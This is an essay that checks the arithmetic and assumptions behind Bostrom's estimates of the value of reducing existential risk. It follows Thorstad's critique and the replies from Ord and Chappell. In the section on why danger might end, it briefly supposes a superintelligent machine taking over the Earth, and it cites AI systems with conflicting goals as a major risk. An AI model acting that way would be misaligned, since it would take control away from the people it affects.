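| Computing power per star | 10⁴² operations per second | Guess, from a speculative design |
| Processing power of a human brain | 10¹⁷ operations per second | Rough estimate |
| Average life of a star | 5 billion years | Rough estimate, with no new stars forming |

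A sphere of that radius contains about 6 × 10⁵¹ kg of ordinary matter, or 3 × 10²¹ times the mass of the Sun. Bostrom doesn't explain the luminosity ratio, but his answer follows if it means one star for every 100 solar masses of matter, most of which is not in stars. That gives 3 × 10¹⁹ stars and 3 × 10¹⁶ habitable planets. Each planet provides 10¹⁸ life-years, for a total of about 3 × 10³⁴. Bostrom gives 10³⁴ life-years, or 10³² lives, as a lower bound.

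Minds that run on computers don't need habitable planets. Each star can power 10⁴² operations per second for 5 billion years, so 3 × 10¹⁹ stars can power about 5 × 10⁷⁸ operations in total. Simulating a brain for one year takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing the total by this number gives roughly 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of a century each, which are the figures Bostrom gives.

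However, Bostrom also gives the total number of operations as 10⁷¹, when his own inputs give between 10⁷⁸ and 10⁷⁹. Most likely, he multiplied 10⁵⁴ years by 10¹⁷ operations per second without converting years into seconds, which gives exactly 10⁷¹. His later work supports the higher figure. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a chapter from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, equates 10⁸⁵ operations with 10⁵⁸ simulated lives, or 10²⁷ operations per life. At that rate, 10⁵² lives would take 10⁷⁹ operations. The error appears in both the journal's version and the one on Bostrom's website, but it doesn't affect his argument because he never uses the number again.

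### Which inputs are guesses?

The reachable distance is the most certain of the inputs. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so nothing that leaves now can ever reach the most distant galaxies. In *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* (2005), the physicist Heyl calculated how far a rocket could travel if it accelerated continuously at the strength of Earth's gravity. On a one-way trip, it could approach galaxies that we now see at a redshift of 1.7 (redshift measures how far cosmic expansion has stretched their light). Time passes so slowly on board at these speeds that the crew could cover 99% of the maximum distance in about a century of their own time. A more recent cosmology article, *The Expanding Universe* (2025), gives a redshift of about 1.8 for the distance light could cover, so newer measurements have hardly changed this input.

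Still, the limit assumes setting off now at almost the speed of light. Leaving later or travelling more slowly would reduce it. Other civilisations may also have got there first, and Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that this becomes more likely as the region considered grows. This is partly why he used only the local supercluster for his estimates that year.

He calls the last three inputs to the biological estimate debatable. A year later, in *How big is the cosmic endowment*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, he supposes that 10% of stars have a planet that is habitable or could be made so, a hundred times the share he assumed in 2013. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopaedia entry, as revised by Pablo (2022), reports his later totals as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars and about 10³⁵ biological lives, roughly 300 times as many lives as in 2013. Nearly all of the increase comes from the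 change in his guess about planets.

The total for computer-based minds rose a millionfold over the same period, to 10⁵⁸ lives, mainly because Bostrom assumed more efficient computers. The earlier figure of 10⁴² operations per second came from an unpublished manuscript by the futurist Robert Bradbury. Bostrom's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁷ operations per second, has better support. According to a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which drew on conversations with more than 30 experts, 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities. If so, Bostrom's estimate is cautious, and the same computers could run a hundred times as many minds.

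Measurements of processing power cannot show whether those minds would have experiences. If simulated brains feel nothing, the 10⁵² lives are worth nothing on Bostrom's assumptions. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, also has to assume that a "human-life-equivalent" will still be a meaningful unit over cosmological time. Digital minds might share memories, merge or live for millions of years, which would make it unclear how many lives to count.

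Bostrom defends his conclusion by saying that the total would still be astronomical if the debatable inputs changed by a few orders of magnitude. This is true of the biological estimate, since dividing 10³² lives by a million still leaves 10²⁶. He also mentions far higher estimates. A civilisation could perform up to 10¹²¹ computations if it saved all the energy within reach until the universe had cooled as far as it ever will, but he doesn't use this figure in his argument.

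### The two headline results

Bostrom's first result uses only the Earth-bound estimate. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸, so a cut of that size in existential risk is worth

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives.

That is a hundred million lives, or as Bostrom puts it, a hundred times the value of a million.

For the second result he takes the 10⁵² lives of the computer-based estimate, but gives only a 1% chance that this much is possible and counts the other 99% as nothing. The future is then worth 10⁵⁰ lives in expectation. He considers a cut of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰. Its value is

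10⁻²⁰ × 10⁻² × 10⁵² = 10³⁰ lives.

However, Bostrom writes that this reduction in risk is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰. This understates his own result by a factor of ten billion. The lower figure appears in both the journal's version and the one on his website. Correcting it strengthens the comparison, but even the printed number would be enough for his argument.

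From these results he suggests that one might argue that "even the tiniest reduction" in existential risk has more expected value than a sure benefit such as saving a billion lives. The first result doesn't support this. It values a cut of 10⁻⁸ at a hundred million lives, a tenth of a billion. The cut that would exactly match a billion lives depends on the size of the future:

| Future | Life-years | Lives | Cut in risk worth a billion lives |
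|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Space, biological people | 10³⁴ | 10³² | 10⁻²³ |
| Space, minds on computers | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² | 10⁻⁴³ |

With Bostrom's 1% credence, the last figure becomes 10⁻⁴¹. For someone who thinks humanity will never leave the Earth, reducing existential risk can still be an excellent use of money, but it has to compete with other causes on cost. Only the estimates that include space settlement favor it so heavily that the size of the reduction seems not to matter.

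The cuts are also larger than they sound. Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Bostrom must mean subtracting 10⁻⁸ from the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, which is much harder than cutting this century's risk by the same amount if the danger continues. We also can't assume that the population will stay at a billion.

### Lives that could exist and lives we should expect

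In his first result, Bostrom treats the number of lives the future could hold as an *expected* loss. Newberry points out that these are different quantities. Humanity might avoid every existential catastrophe and still have fewer descendants than its resources allow, for example because people preferred small families. Bostrom allows for doubt in his second result by using the 1%, but he gives no reason for choosing that number over 10% or 0.001%.

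Newberry tries to estimate the expected number of future lives directly. For an Earth-bound future, he assumes humanity will last a million years, based mostly on how long other species have lasted, with 11 billion lives a century. This comes to about 10¹⁴ lives, a hundredth of Bostrom's figure, so reducing existential risk by 10⁻⁸ would still be worth a million lives.

Larger futures raise the average even when they are improbable. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and Newberry calculates that a civilisation using it could support around 10²⁷ lives before the Sun's main phase ended. Even at a one in a million chance, this future would add 10²¹ lives to the average, ten million times as many as the Earth-bound future.

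By the same logic, Newberry's overall answer of about 10³⁰ lives seems too low. His figure for biological people spread through the reachable universe is 10⁴⁵, and a one in a million chance of that would alone add 10³⁹ lives to the expected value. An expected value depends almost entirely on the largest future one takes seriously, which is also the future people know least about. Bostrom warns in a note that theories that add up value have unresolved problems with extremely small chances.

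### How sure can anyone be of the risk?

For Bostrom, the probability of a catastrophe is roughly how confident an ideally reasonable observer would be that it will happen, given the evidence now available. In his example, if you can't tell whether a cave has a hungry lion in it, going in is risky in the sense that matters for your decision, even if the cave is in fact empty. The probabilities in these calculations can't be frequencies, because nobody can observe how often humanity goes extinct.

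On this definition, new information can change the risk. If you shine a torch into the cave and see no lion, the risk disappears, although you haven't made the cave any safer. A study showing that a feared technology is harmless would likewise reduce existential risk without saving anyone. The multiplication gives the value of an action only when the action itself makes catastrophe less likely. A study can still be valuable, because people may act differently once they know the result.

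Rough judgements of this kind are common in other fields. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, gives the example of the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* without large statistical trials to rely on. Doing nothing is also a choice, so people may have to decide using only imprecise and disputed probabilities.

Precise calculations can mislead too. Bostrom's warning about very small estimates comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which the *Journal of Risk Research* published in 2010. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they give the probability *if their argument is sound*. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the soundness of the argument. The probability we want is

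P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, which is a thousand times larger than a calculated risk of one in a billion.

One in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Experts also make errors when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

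Their main example is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated that the chance of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the risk the physicists had calculated.

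The safety case did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived similar natural collisions, but if the Earth had not survived, nobody would be alive to notice. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, they got a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original estimate. The example supports the claim that expert arguments often have hidden flaws, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The probability of disaster given a flaw is the hardest number in the formula to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be.

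Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, an unnoticed mistake could mean that the real risk is much higher, but there is almost no room for it to be lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study, mentions an extreme example, a physicist who spoke of collider risks below 10⁻⁴⁰. To be that confident overall, he would need to be almost impossibly sure that he had made no mistake.

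The remedy is to have several independent arguments, so that disaster requires all of them to fail. In the later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, for example, physicists argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that the long lives of certain stars rule out the dangerous kinds even if both of those arguments are wrong.

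The same doubts apply to estimates of how much an action reduces existential risk. Suppose a policy has a 50.1% chance of lowering the risk by 10⁻⁷ and a 49.9% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is worth two million lives on the Earth-bound estimate. If the percentages were swapped, the expected result would be a loss of two million lives. Nobody can estimate a policy's chance of lowering the risk to within a fifth of a percentage point. A vast future multiplies the errors in the estimate along with the benefits. Bostrom's headline results assume a reduction of known size.

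### The indirect effects of saving a billion lives

Saving a billion lives, the benefit Bostrom uses for comparison, would also raise or lower total existential risk. He thinks this indirect effect is "almost certainly" larger than the direct benefit to the people saved.

On the Earth-bound estimate, this would be true if saving a billion people changed the risk by more than 10⁻⁷, which is the difference between 5% and 5.00001%. A billion people are about an eighth of the world's population, and it is hard to believe that their work, votes and children would change humanity's chances by less than that. With 10⁵⁰ expected lives, a change of more than 10⁻⁴¹ would be enough.

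Bostrom's claim specifies the size of the effect but leaves its direction open. The survivors might include scientists who prevent a pandemic, and a world that had just saved a billion people might be more stable and cooperative. The survivors might also speed up the development of dangerous technology or add to the pressures that lead to war. If these possibilities seemed exactly balanced, their *expected* effect would be zero, and saving a billion people would be good overall because of the lives saved, even though the actual effect would almost certainly outweigh those lives. But an exact balance is unlikely when there are specific reasons on both sides. An altruist who accepts the calculation would therefore have to judge which reasons are stronger before concluding that saving a billion people was good overall.

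## Does the calculation hold if danger lasts for many centuries?

If humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction in every century, surviving this one adds only a few more centuries on average. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ Earth-bound lives are spread over ten million centuries, so almost all of them depend on humanity also surviving the dangers of many later centuries. This is the philosopher David Thorstad's main objection. He grants Bostrom the total view and the use of expected value, but argues that reducing existential risk may still be worth far less than Bostrom thought.

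### Risk per century and over the whole future

Period risk is the chance of catastrophe within one stretch of time, here a century. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole future. If the period risk is *r* in each of *N* centuries, the cumulative risk is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*.

If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has about a 33% chance of surviving five centuries and an 11% chance of surviving ten. Its chance of surviving ten million centuries, written as a decimal, has more than 969,000 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

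If the risk is constant, it can be no higher than about 1.8 in a million per century for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long. (The draft of Thorstad's paper gives 1.6.) That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 15 to 20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's "small" cut of 10⁻⁸ in cumulative risk may be an enormous cut in the risk per century, which people today could hardly bring about in distant centuries.

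When Thorstad posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord replied that the action Bostrom is valuing doesn't have to cause the later safety. Risk might fall for other reasons, and the action need only help humanity survive until then. Ord is right, but Bostrom's figure still needs a correction. Cutting this century's risk by *d* raises the chance of surviving the whole period by *d* multiplied by the chance of surviving all the later centuries. Bostrom's multiplication in effect sets the chance of surviving the later centuries at 100%, but a constant risk of 20% per century makes it practically zero.

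### The Simple Model

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to work out what a cut in risk is worth under continuing danger. The later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, calls it the Simple Model. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. The risk *r* never changes, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards. The expected value of the future is then

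*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone reduces the risk in this century alone. If humanity survives the century, it gets *v* for that century plus a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. An absolute cut subtracts *d* from the risk. This raises the chance of getting that total by *d*, so the cut is worth *dv*/*r*. A relative cut removes a fraction *f* of the existing risk, which lowers the risk by *fr*, so it is worth *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

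Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating it altogether is worth only one century. A cut of a fixed size is worth less when the risk is higher, because the future it protects is shorter. Taking one percentage point off a 20% risk is worth a tenth as much as taking it off a 2% risk.

In this model, high risk weakens the case for prevention and low risk strengthens it, which is the opposite of how people usually argue. Ord had already pointed this out in *The Precipice*. However, the model leaves out the cost of reducing risk. Removing a percentage point may be much easier when the risk is 20% than when it is 2%, and Thorstad acknowledges that this could complicate the result.

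### Fifty lives or a million

Bostrom's Earth-bound estimate assumes a billion people living for a century each, so *v* is 10⁹ lives. With a risk of 20% in every century, a cut of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk is worth

10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ / 0.2 = 50 lives.

Bostrom's figure for a cut of the same size is 100 million lives, two million times as many.

Suppose, though, that there is a 1% chance that risk becomes negligible after this century and stays negligible for the rest of the billion years. The expected number of lives that depend on surviving this century is then at least 1% of 10¹⁶, or 10¹⁴, and the same reduction in risk saves about a million lives in expectation. The other 99% chance, that danger continues at 20% a century, adds about 50. Someone who is almost sure that Thorstad's model is correct should therefore give an estimate about 20,000 times higher than the model's.

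The calculated number of lives depends almost entirely on the probability of lasting safety. Each percentage point added to that probability adds a million lives, while doubling or halving the risk in the dangerous scenario changes the total by a few dozen lives.

*High risk, low reward* considers whether anything else could make reducing risk very valuable while risk remains at 20% per century. Future centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people will be alive or their lives will be better. If the *N*th century is worth *N* times as much as the present one, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth half a century at today's value. If it is worth *N*² times as much, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. Even if value grows with *N*³, as it would if people settled space in all directions at a steady speed, the cut is worth only about 60 centuries. At a risk of 0.2% per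 century, the same three assumptions give 50, about 50,000 and 75 million centuries.

Reducing risk permanently by a moderate amount doesn't help much either. Cutting the risk in every future century by 10%, from 20% to 18%, is worth five-ninths of one century. A 90% cut is worth only 45 centuries, because humanity would still face a 2% risk in each century.

### The time of perils

The remaining possibility is that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation acquires the power to destroy itself before it learns to limit that power. If it survives, it may be safe for a very long time.

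To represent this, Thorstad supposes that the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then falls to a lower level for good. Let *S* be the value of the safe future, counted from its beginning. A relative cut of *f* in this century's risk is worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *S*.

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than *fv*. The rest is the gain from reaching safety. The cut saves humanity this century with probability *fr*, but humanity must then survive the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries before it can enjoy *S*.

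With a 20% risk during the peril, a 10% relative cut is worth the following multiples of *v*:

| Later risk per century | 2 centuries of peril | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for two centuries of peril followed by a risk of 0.1%. His table gives 16, which is what the formula yields.)

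He compares the two ends of the table to a personal danger. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long and happy life if they survive, should go to great lengths to survive. If they faced the same daily chance for a whole year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would be better off enjoying the time they had.

Thorstad thinks that once the peril lasts close to 50 centuries, or the later risk reaches 1%, no further refinement is likely to make prevention extremely valuable. This claim is too strong, at least for a long peril. Even the lowest later risk in the table, 0.01%, gives an average safe future of about 10,000 centuries, which is a thousandth as long as Bostrom's Earth-bound future. If the safe period lasted ten million centuries, the 10% cut would be worth 160,000 centuries after a two-century peril and still nearly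 four centuries after a 50-century peril.

If the danger lasts 50 centuries instead of two, the value of reaching safety falls by a factor of about 45,000. That is a huge reduction for an Earth-bound future, but it is small compared with the gap between Bostrom's estimates, since his figure of 10³² lives for biological people in space is 10¹⁶ times his Earth-bound figure.

The formula also shows that expecting high risk to continue weakens the case, but high risk now need not. For a relative cut in risk, the factor *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) is greatest when *r* equals 1/*N*, so if the peril lasts five centuries, the cut raises the chance of reaching safety most when the risk is 20% a century.

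### Why might the danger end?

Bostrom argued in 2013 that a civilisation would be fairly safe once it had reached technological maturity in good condition. It would have many self-sustaining space colonies, so a disaster on one planet could not kill everyone. It would have few dangerous technologies left to discover. It would be superintelligent, or could consult superintelligent advisers, so it would be better at foreseeing dangers and planning against them, and it would have the technology to act on those plans. Finally, if a civilisation without a single decision-making authority is bound to degenerate, then one that has not degenerated must be able to solve problems of global coordination.

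These reasons concern what happens after maturity, and Bostrom doesn't say how long reaching it will take. Thorstad's formula shows how much the delay matters, so his objections focus on whether safety could come soon.

Thorstad accepts that space colonies would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. He attributes most of the danger to engineered diseases and to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. Thorstad doubts that a few settlers on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine able to take over the Earth, or that people who could release a deadly pathogen here would be unable to send it there. Distance would offer more protection between star systems, since even a signal takes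 years to cross it, but settling them would take many millennia. This is a good objection to expecting safety from early colonies, but it has less force against Bostrom's mature civilisation, whose colonies would be far apart.

Pessimists usually argue that risk is high because new technology gives people unprecedented destructive power. Thorstad replies that, if so, still more powerful technology should make it higher. Bostrom would answer that discoveries run out. Some dangers also come from passing through a stage for the first time, so they don't recur every century at the same rate. But a weapon doesn't become harmless once it is familiar. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and any danger they pose will last as long as people can build them. If discoveries ran out, new dangers would stop appearing, but controlling the old ones would still require foresight and coordination.

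Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, and Ord lists virtues that a whole civilisation could acquire, such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad asks how much difference these could make. The government of a country with 5% of the world's people already has reason to care about a twentieth of those at risk. If that country became part of a united humanity, its decisions would have to take into account twenty times as many people. The increase would be smaller for India and China, which each have more than 15% of the world's people. Unity could therefore make prevention up to twenty times as important to these countries, but Thorstad says risk needs to fall by much more than this. As for patience, he doubts that impatient voters would support a government that made large sacrifices for the distant future.

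Coordination could reduce risk by more than the argument about unity implies. Twenty countries might each want to stop a dangerous arms race and still continue it, because none trusts the others to stop. A single authority could end the race even if it cared no more about the danger than they did, so the reduction in risk need not be proportional to the increase in concern.

Keeping the risk low permanently is harder than reducing it once. If the present generation runs a one-in-ten risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million per generation. Thorstad also points out that no generation can supervise or punish its descendants. Ord, who praised this part of the paper, has suggested a constitution for humanity that would give each generation a smaller share of a fixed risk budget than the one before.

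Economic growth offers another possible route to safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a model in 2020 in which existential risk rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of a separate safety sector. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing, and they have more to lose from a catastrophe. An ideally run society would therefore move a growing share of its workers and research into safety. Under certain conditions, this shift drives the risk towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Risk would rise at first and then fall, as some economists think pollution does when countries grow richer.

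Thorstad regards this as among the best arguments for a time of perils, but *High risk, low reward* raises three problems. Pessimists mostly fear new technology, not consumption, and Aschenbrenner's proofs may not apply to technology. Work on safety can also create danger, because the ability to deflect asteroids from the Earth could be used to direct them towards it. And real societies don't allocate resources ideally. Each country would like the others to pay for protection that everyone enjoys, and most of the people who would benefit haven't been born.

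These objections are reasons to doubt that growth will bring safety, but they don't show that it won't. Thorstad himself calls the arguments from wisdom, growth and space settlement inconclusive. He also doesn't assess whether advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage the risks, because this raises too many questions for a single paper. Bostrom's hopes for foresight and coordination depend heavily on superintelligence, so Thorstad leaves the version of the time of perils closest to Bostrom's own view largely untested.

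### Other dangers in the background

A programme that succeeds against one danger still leaves humanity exposed to the others. Thorstad illustrates this with a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined spending $250 billion to lower the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% of its current level. They assumed that extinction would deprive humanity of 10¹⁶ years of life (ten billion people for a million years). By one of their methods, the biological risk was 5 to 14 in 100,000 per century, and the programme would cost $18 to $50 for each year of life gained.

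Those million years are only available if nothing else destroys humanity first. Thorstad recalculates the cost with total existential risk, from all causes, at either 1% or 20% a century:

| What the programme achieves | Total risk of 1% a century | Total risk of 20% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers biological risk in every century | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 |
| Lowers it in this century only | $1,800–5,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

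For comparison, he puts the cost of gaining a year of life through the best global health charities at about $100. Most of the recalculated costs are far higher, though some would still be acceptable to governments, which often value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. The estimate of biological risk matters just as much. Another of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's methods puts that risk at 0.5 to 2% a century. At that level, even the least favourable combination in the table costs only $250 to $1,000 per year of life.

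Ord defends the original assumption of a million years, which is typical for a species. The nautilus, a shelled relative of the squid, has been around for some 500 million years. If humanity had even a one in 400 chance of lasting as long, he argues, that alone would make a million years too low as an average. (A four-hundredth of 500 million is 1.25 million.) The arithmetic is correct, but the nautilus is a poor guide to humanity's chance of lasting that long. Ord picked it from a vast number of lineages because it had survived, and it has never had the means to destroy itself.

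### A future with few people

Lasting safety would produce 10¹⁶ lives only if people kept having enough children. Thorstad argues that Bostrom and other longtermists calculate how many people the Earth or the galaxy *could* support, when they should ask how many there are likely to be. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and women in South Korea averaged 1.1 in 2022.

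The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears worked out what would happen if fertility settled at 1.66 children per woman everywhere. A stable population needs about 2.1, so each generation would be roughly four-fifths the size of the one before. At that rate, all the generations together would total only about five times the first. As Thorstad reports their results, no more than 20 to 30 billion people would be born from now on, even if there were no existential risk. With 1.8 children per woman, the total is still only about 30 billion.

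On that projection, reducing the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ is worth at most 300 lives, however safe the future is. On the total view, encouraging larger families might then do more good than preventing extinction.

Thorstad gives two reasons why the descendants of groups with high fertility may not gradually become most of the population: fertility is falling in those groups too, and children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size. Washing machines, shorter working hours and fertility treatment have not stopped the decline so far either. These are good reasons to take a shrinking population seriously for the next few centuries, but they are much weaker evidence about the next million years, when a small change in fertility could make the population grow again. The philosopher Chappell doubts that standard population models will still apply once someone has invented artificial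 wombs. Thorstad himself notes that digital minds, if their designers made them value expansion, would be much more likely than people to fill the available space.

Ord thinks the number of people a region can support is a crude guide to its future population, but probably a better one than projecting current trends for millions of years. He says that adding a possible population collapse to the calculation wouldn't change the expected value much. That is true if the collapse is merely likely. For example, if there is a 90% chance that humanity dwindles away and a 10% chance that it fills the Earth for a billion years, the expected number of lives is still about 10¹⁵.

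### How safe would a space-faring civilisation have to be?

A model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney allows for both continuing risk and an enormous future. Tarsney compares two ways of spending a million dollars. One resembles a good global health programme and is certain to produce 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. After that, people begin to settle space in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star they settle adds 5% as much value as the Earth has today. Expansion continues until humanity dies out, and the risk of extinction is the same every year.

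According to Thorstad's summary of the results, preventing extinction is the better use of the money if the annual risk is below 0.0135%, or about 1.34% a century. The case for preventing extinction therefore doesn't require the level of safety Bostrom assumes. A civilisation with a 1% risk per century would last only 10,000 years on average, but by then it could have settled a region 900 light years in radius.

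Thorstad thinks settlers move on too quickly in the model. He supposes that a new colony takes a thousand years to become crowded enough for people to want to leave, and that the next star is five light years away. Expansion then averages about 0.5% of the speed of light, a twentieth of the original speed. At that rate, prevention is the better choice only if the risk is below about 0.145% a century.

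Slowing the settlers twentyfold cuts the number of stars they reach by any given date by a factor of about 8,000 (20³), but the acceptable risk falls only about ninefold. This is because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so a civilisation that lasts somewhat longer achieves far more. Both thresholds are still far below the 20% a century that the pessimists start from. Even in Tarsney's version, the risk would have to fall at least fifteenfold to meet the threshold.

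Thorstad's summary treats the annual risk as a single known number. In a comment on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, Chappell praises Tarsney for also accounting for uncertainty about the number.

### How likely is lasting safety?

Uncertainty about the risk raises the value of prevention, because the possibilities with very low risk add so much to the average. Suppose the long-run risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% a century. The correct method is to use the Simple Model to calculate the value of surviving this century under each possibility, and then take the average. The results are five centuries and 1,000 centuries, so the average is about 500. Putting the average risk of about 10% into the model instead would give only about ten centuries.

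Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, makes this a general principle. He argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, unless equally large dangers on the other side cancel them out. Showing that a low-stakes model is probably right is therefore not enough to show that the expected stakes are low. On this basis, he objects to Thorstad treating "inconclusive" arguments for the time of perils hypothesis as a serious problem for longtermism, when the question is whether the hypothesis has a negligible probability. Ord and colleagues reasoned similarly about particle colliders, where most of the risk came from the possibility that the safety calculation was wrong.

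In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) tries assuming a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that humanity, having escaped one catastrophe, would escape all the others until risk falls that low. Together, these divide the value of preventing a catastrophe by 100, which hardly matters if the future could hold 10⁵² lives.

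In the comments on Chappell's essay, Toby Crisford objected that anyone who gives a 10% chance to a vast future must also think that a civilisation that has already survived for a long time has almost no chance of dying out in any particular century. That can sound as overconfident as ruling out lasting safety altogether. Crisford then withdrew the objection. If the risk in the *N*th century is about 1/*N*, nobody has to believe that the risk suddenly drops to near zero, and the expected length of the future is still infinite. One should also expect a gradual decline like this if the true risk is constant but unknown, since each century survived is evidence that it is low.

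Over a limited period, the total is finite and less impressive. Suppose the risk is one in five this century, one in six in the next, then one in seven, and so on for ten million centuries. Humanity could then expect to survive about 58 centuries, and Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk would be worth about 730 Earth-bound lives. At a constant 20% risk, the figures are four centuries and 50 lives, but 730 is still far less than a million. A decline this slow makes prevention enormously valuable only if humanity also grows, for example by settling space.

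In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a December 2025 post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad replied that Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog assign convenient probabilities without giving evidence for them. The version of the time of perils that produces very high values combines several claims: that risk is now 10 to 20% a century, that it will fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and that it will then stay low for a million or a billion years without exception. Countless other detailed stories about the far future are possible, and most must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. In Thorstad's deliberately silly example, everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. He sees no reason to give the time of perils a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵, without a substantial argument for it.

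The list makes lasting safety look less likely than it is. A valuable future doesn't require high risk today, and if risk were already low and stayed low, cutting it by a given absolute amount would be worth even more. The other claims are also connected, because institutions or technologies that could reduce risk ten-thousandfold might well be able to keep it low. People also want to avoid extinction and will work to do so, whereas nobody is working towards an eternity of carols. These points don't establish a probability of 1%, but they make 10⁻¹⁵ very hard to justify.

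In his comments on the exchange, Chappell says his essay was about how expected value works and was not meant to defend a particular probability. He also rejects the idea that only people who believe in lasting safety have to argue for their position. He thinks people can reasonably start from different views of what is plausible, and it seems rash to him to be nearly certain about the limits of technology even a few centuries from now.

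How much this disagreement matters depends on which of Bostrom's futures is at stake. For a cut of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk, with danger otherwise continuing at 20% a century, the values are roughly:

| Chance that this future is secure after this century | Earth only (10¹⁶ lives) | Biological people in space (10³² lives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million lives | 10²² lives |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1,050 lives | 10¹⁹ lives |
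| 10⁻¹⁵ | 50 lives | 1 billion lives |

Ord suggested that Bostrom's reasoning needs only a small chance of lasting safety, "say 1 in 1 million". That chance is too small on the Earth-bound estimate, where it would add only 100 lives to the 50, but it is more than enough on estimates that include space settlement.

Thorstad combines many objections, each of which lowers the estimated value of prevention by a few orders of magnitude. An advocate can answer any one objection by saying that it has a 1% chance of being wrong, but each such answer divides the value by another hundred. After two more such answers, the million lives in the Earth-bound case become 100. The space estimates can stay large after many more reductions, but only by relying on ever smaller chances of an ever larger future.

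## Should a tiny chance of a vast gain decide what we do?

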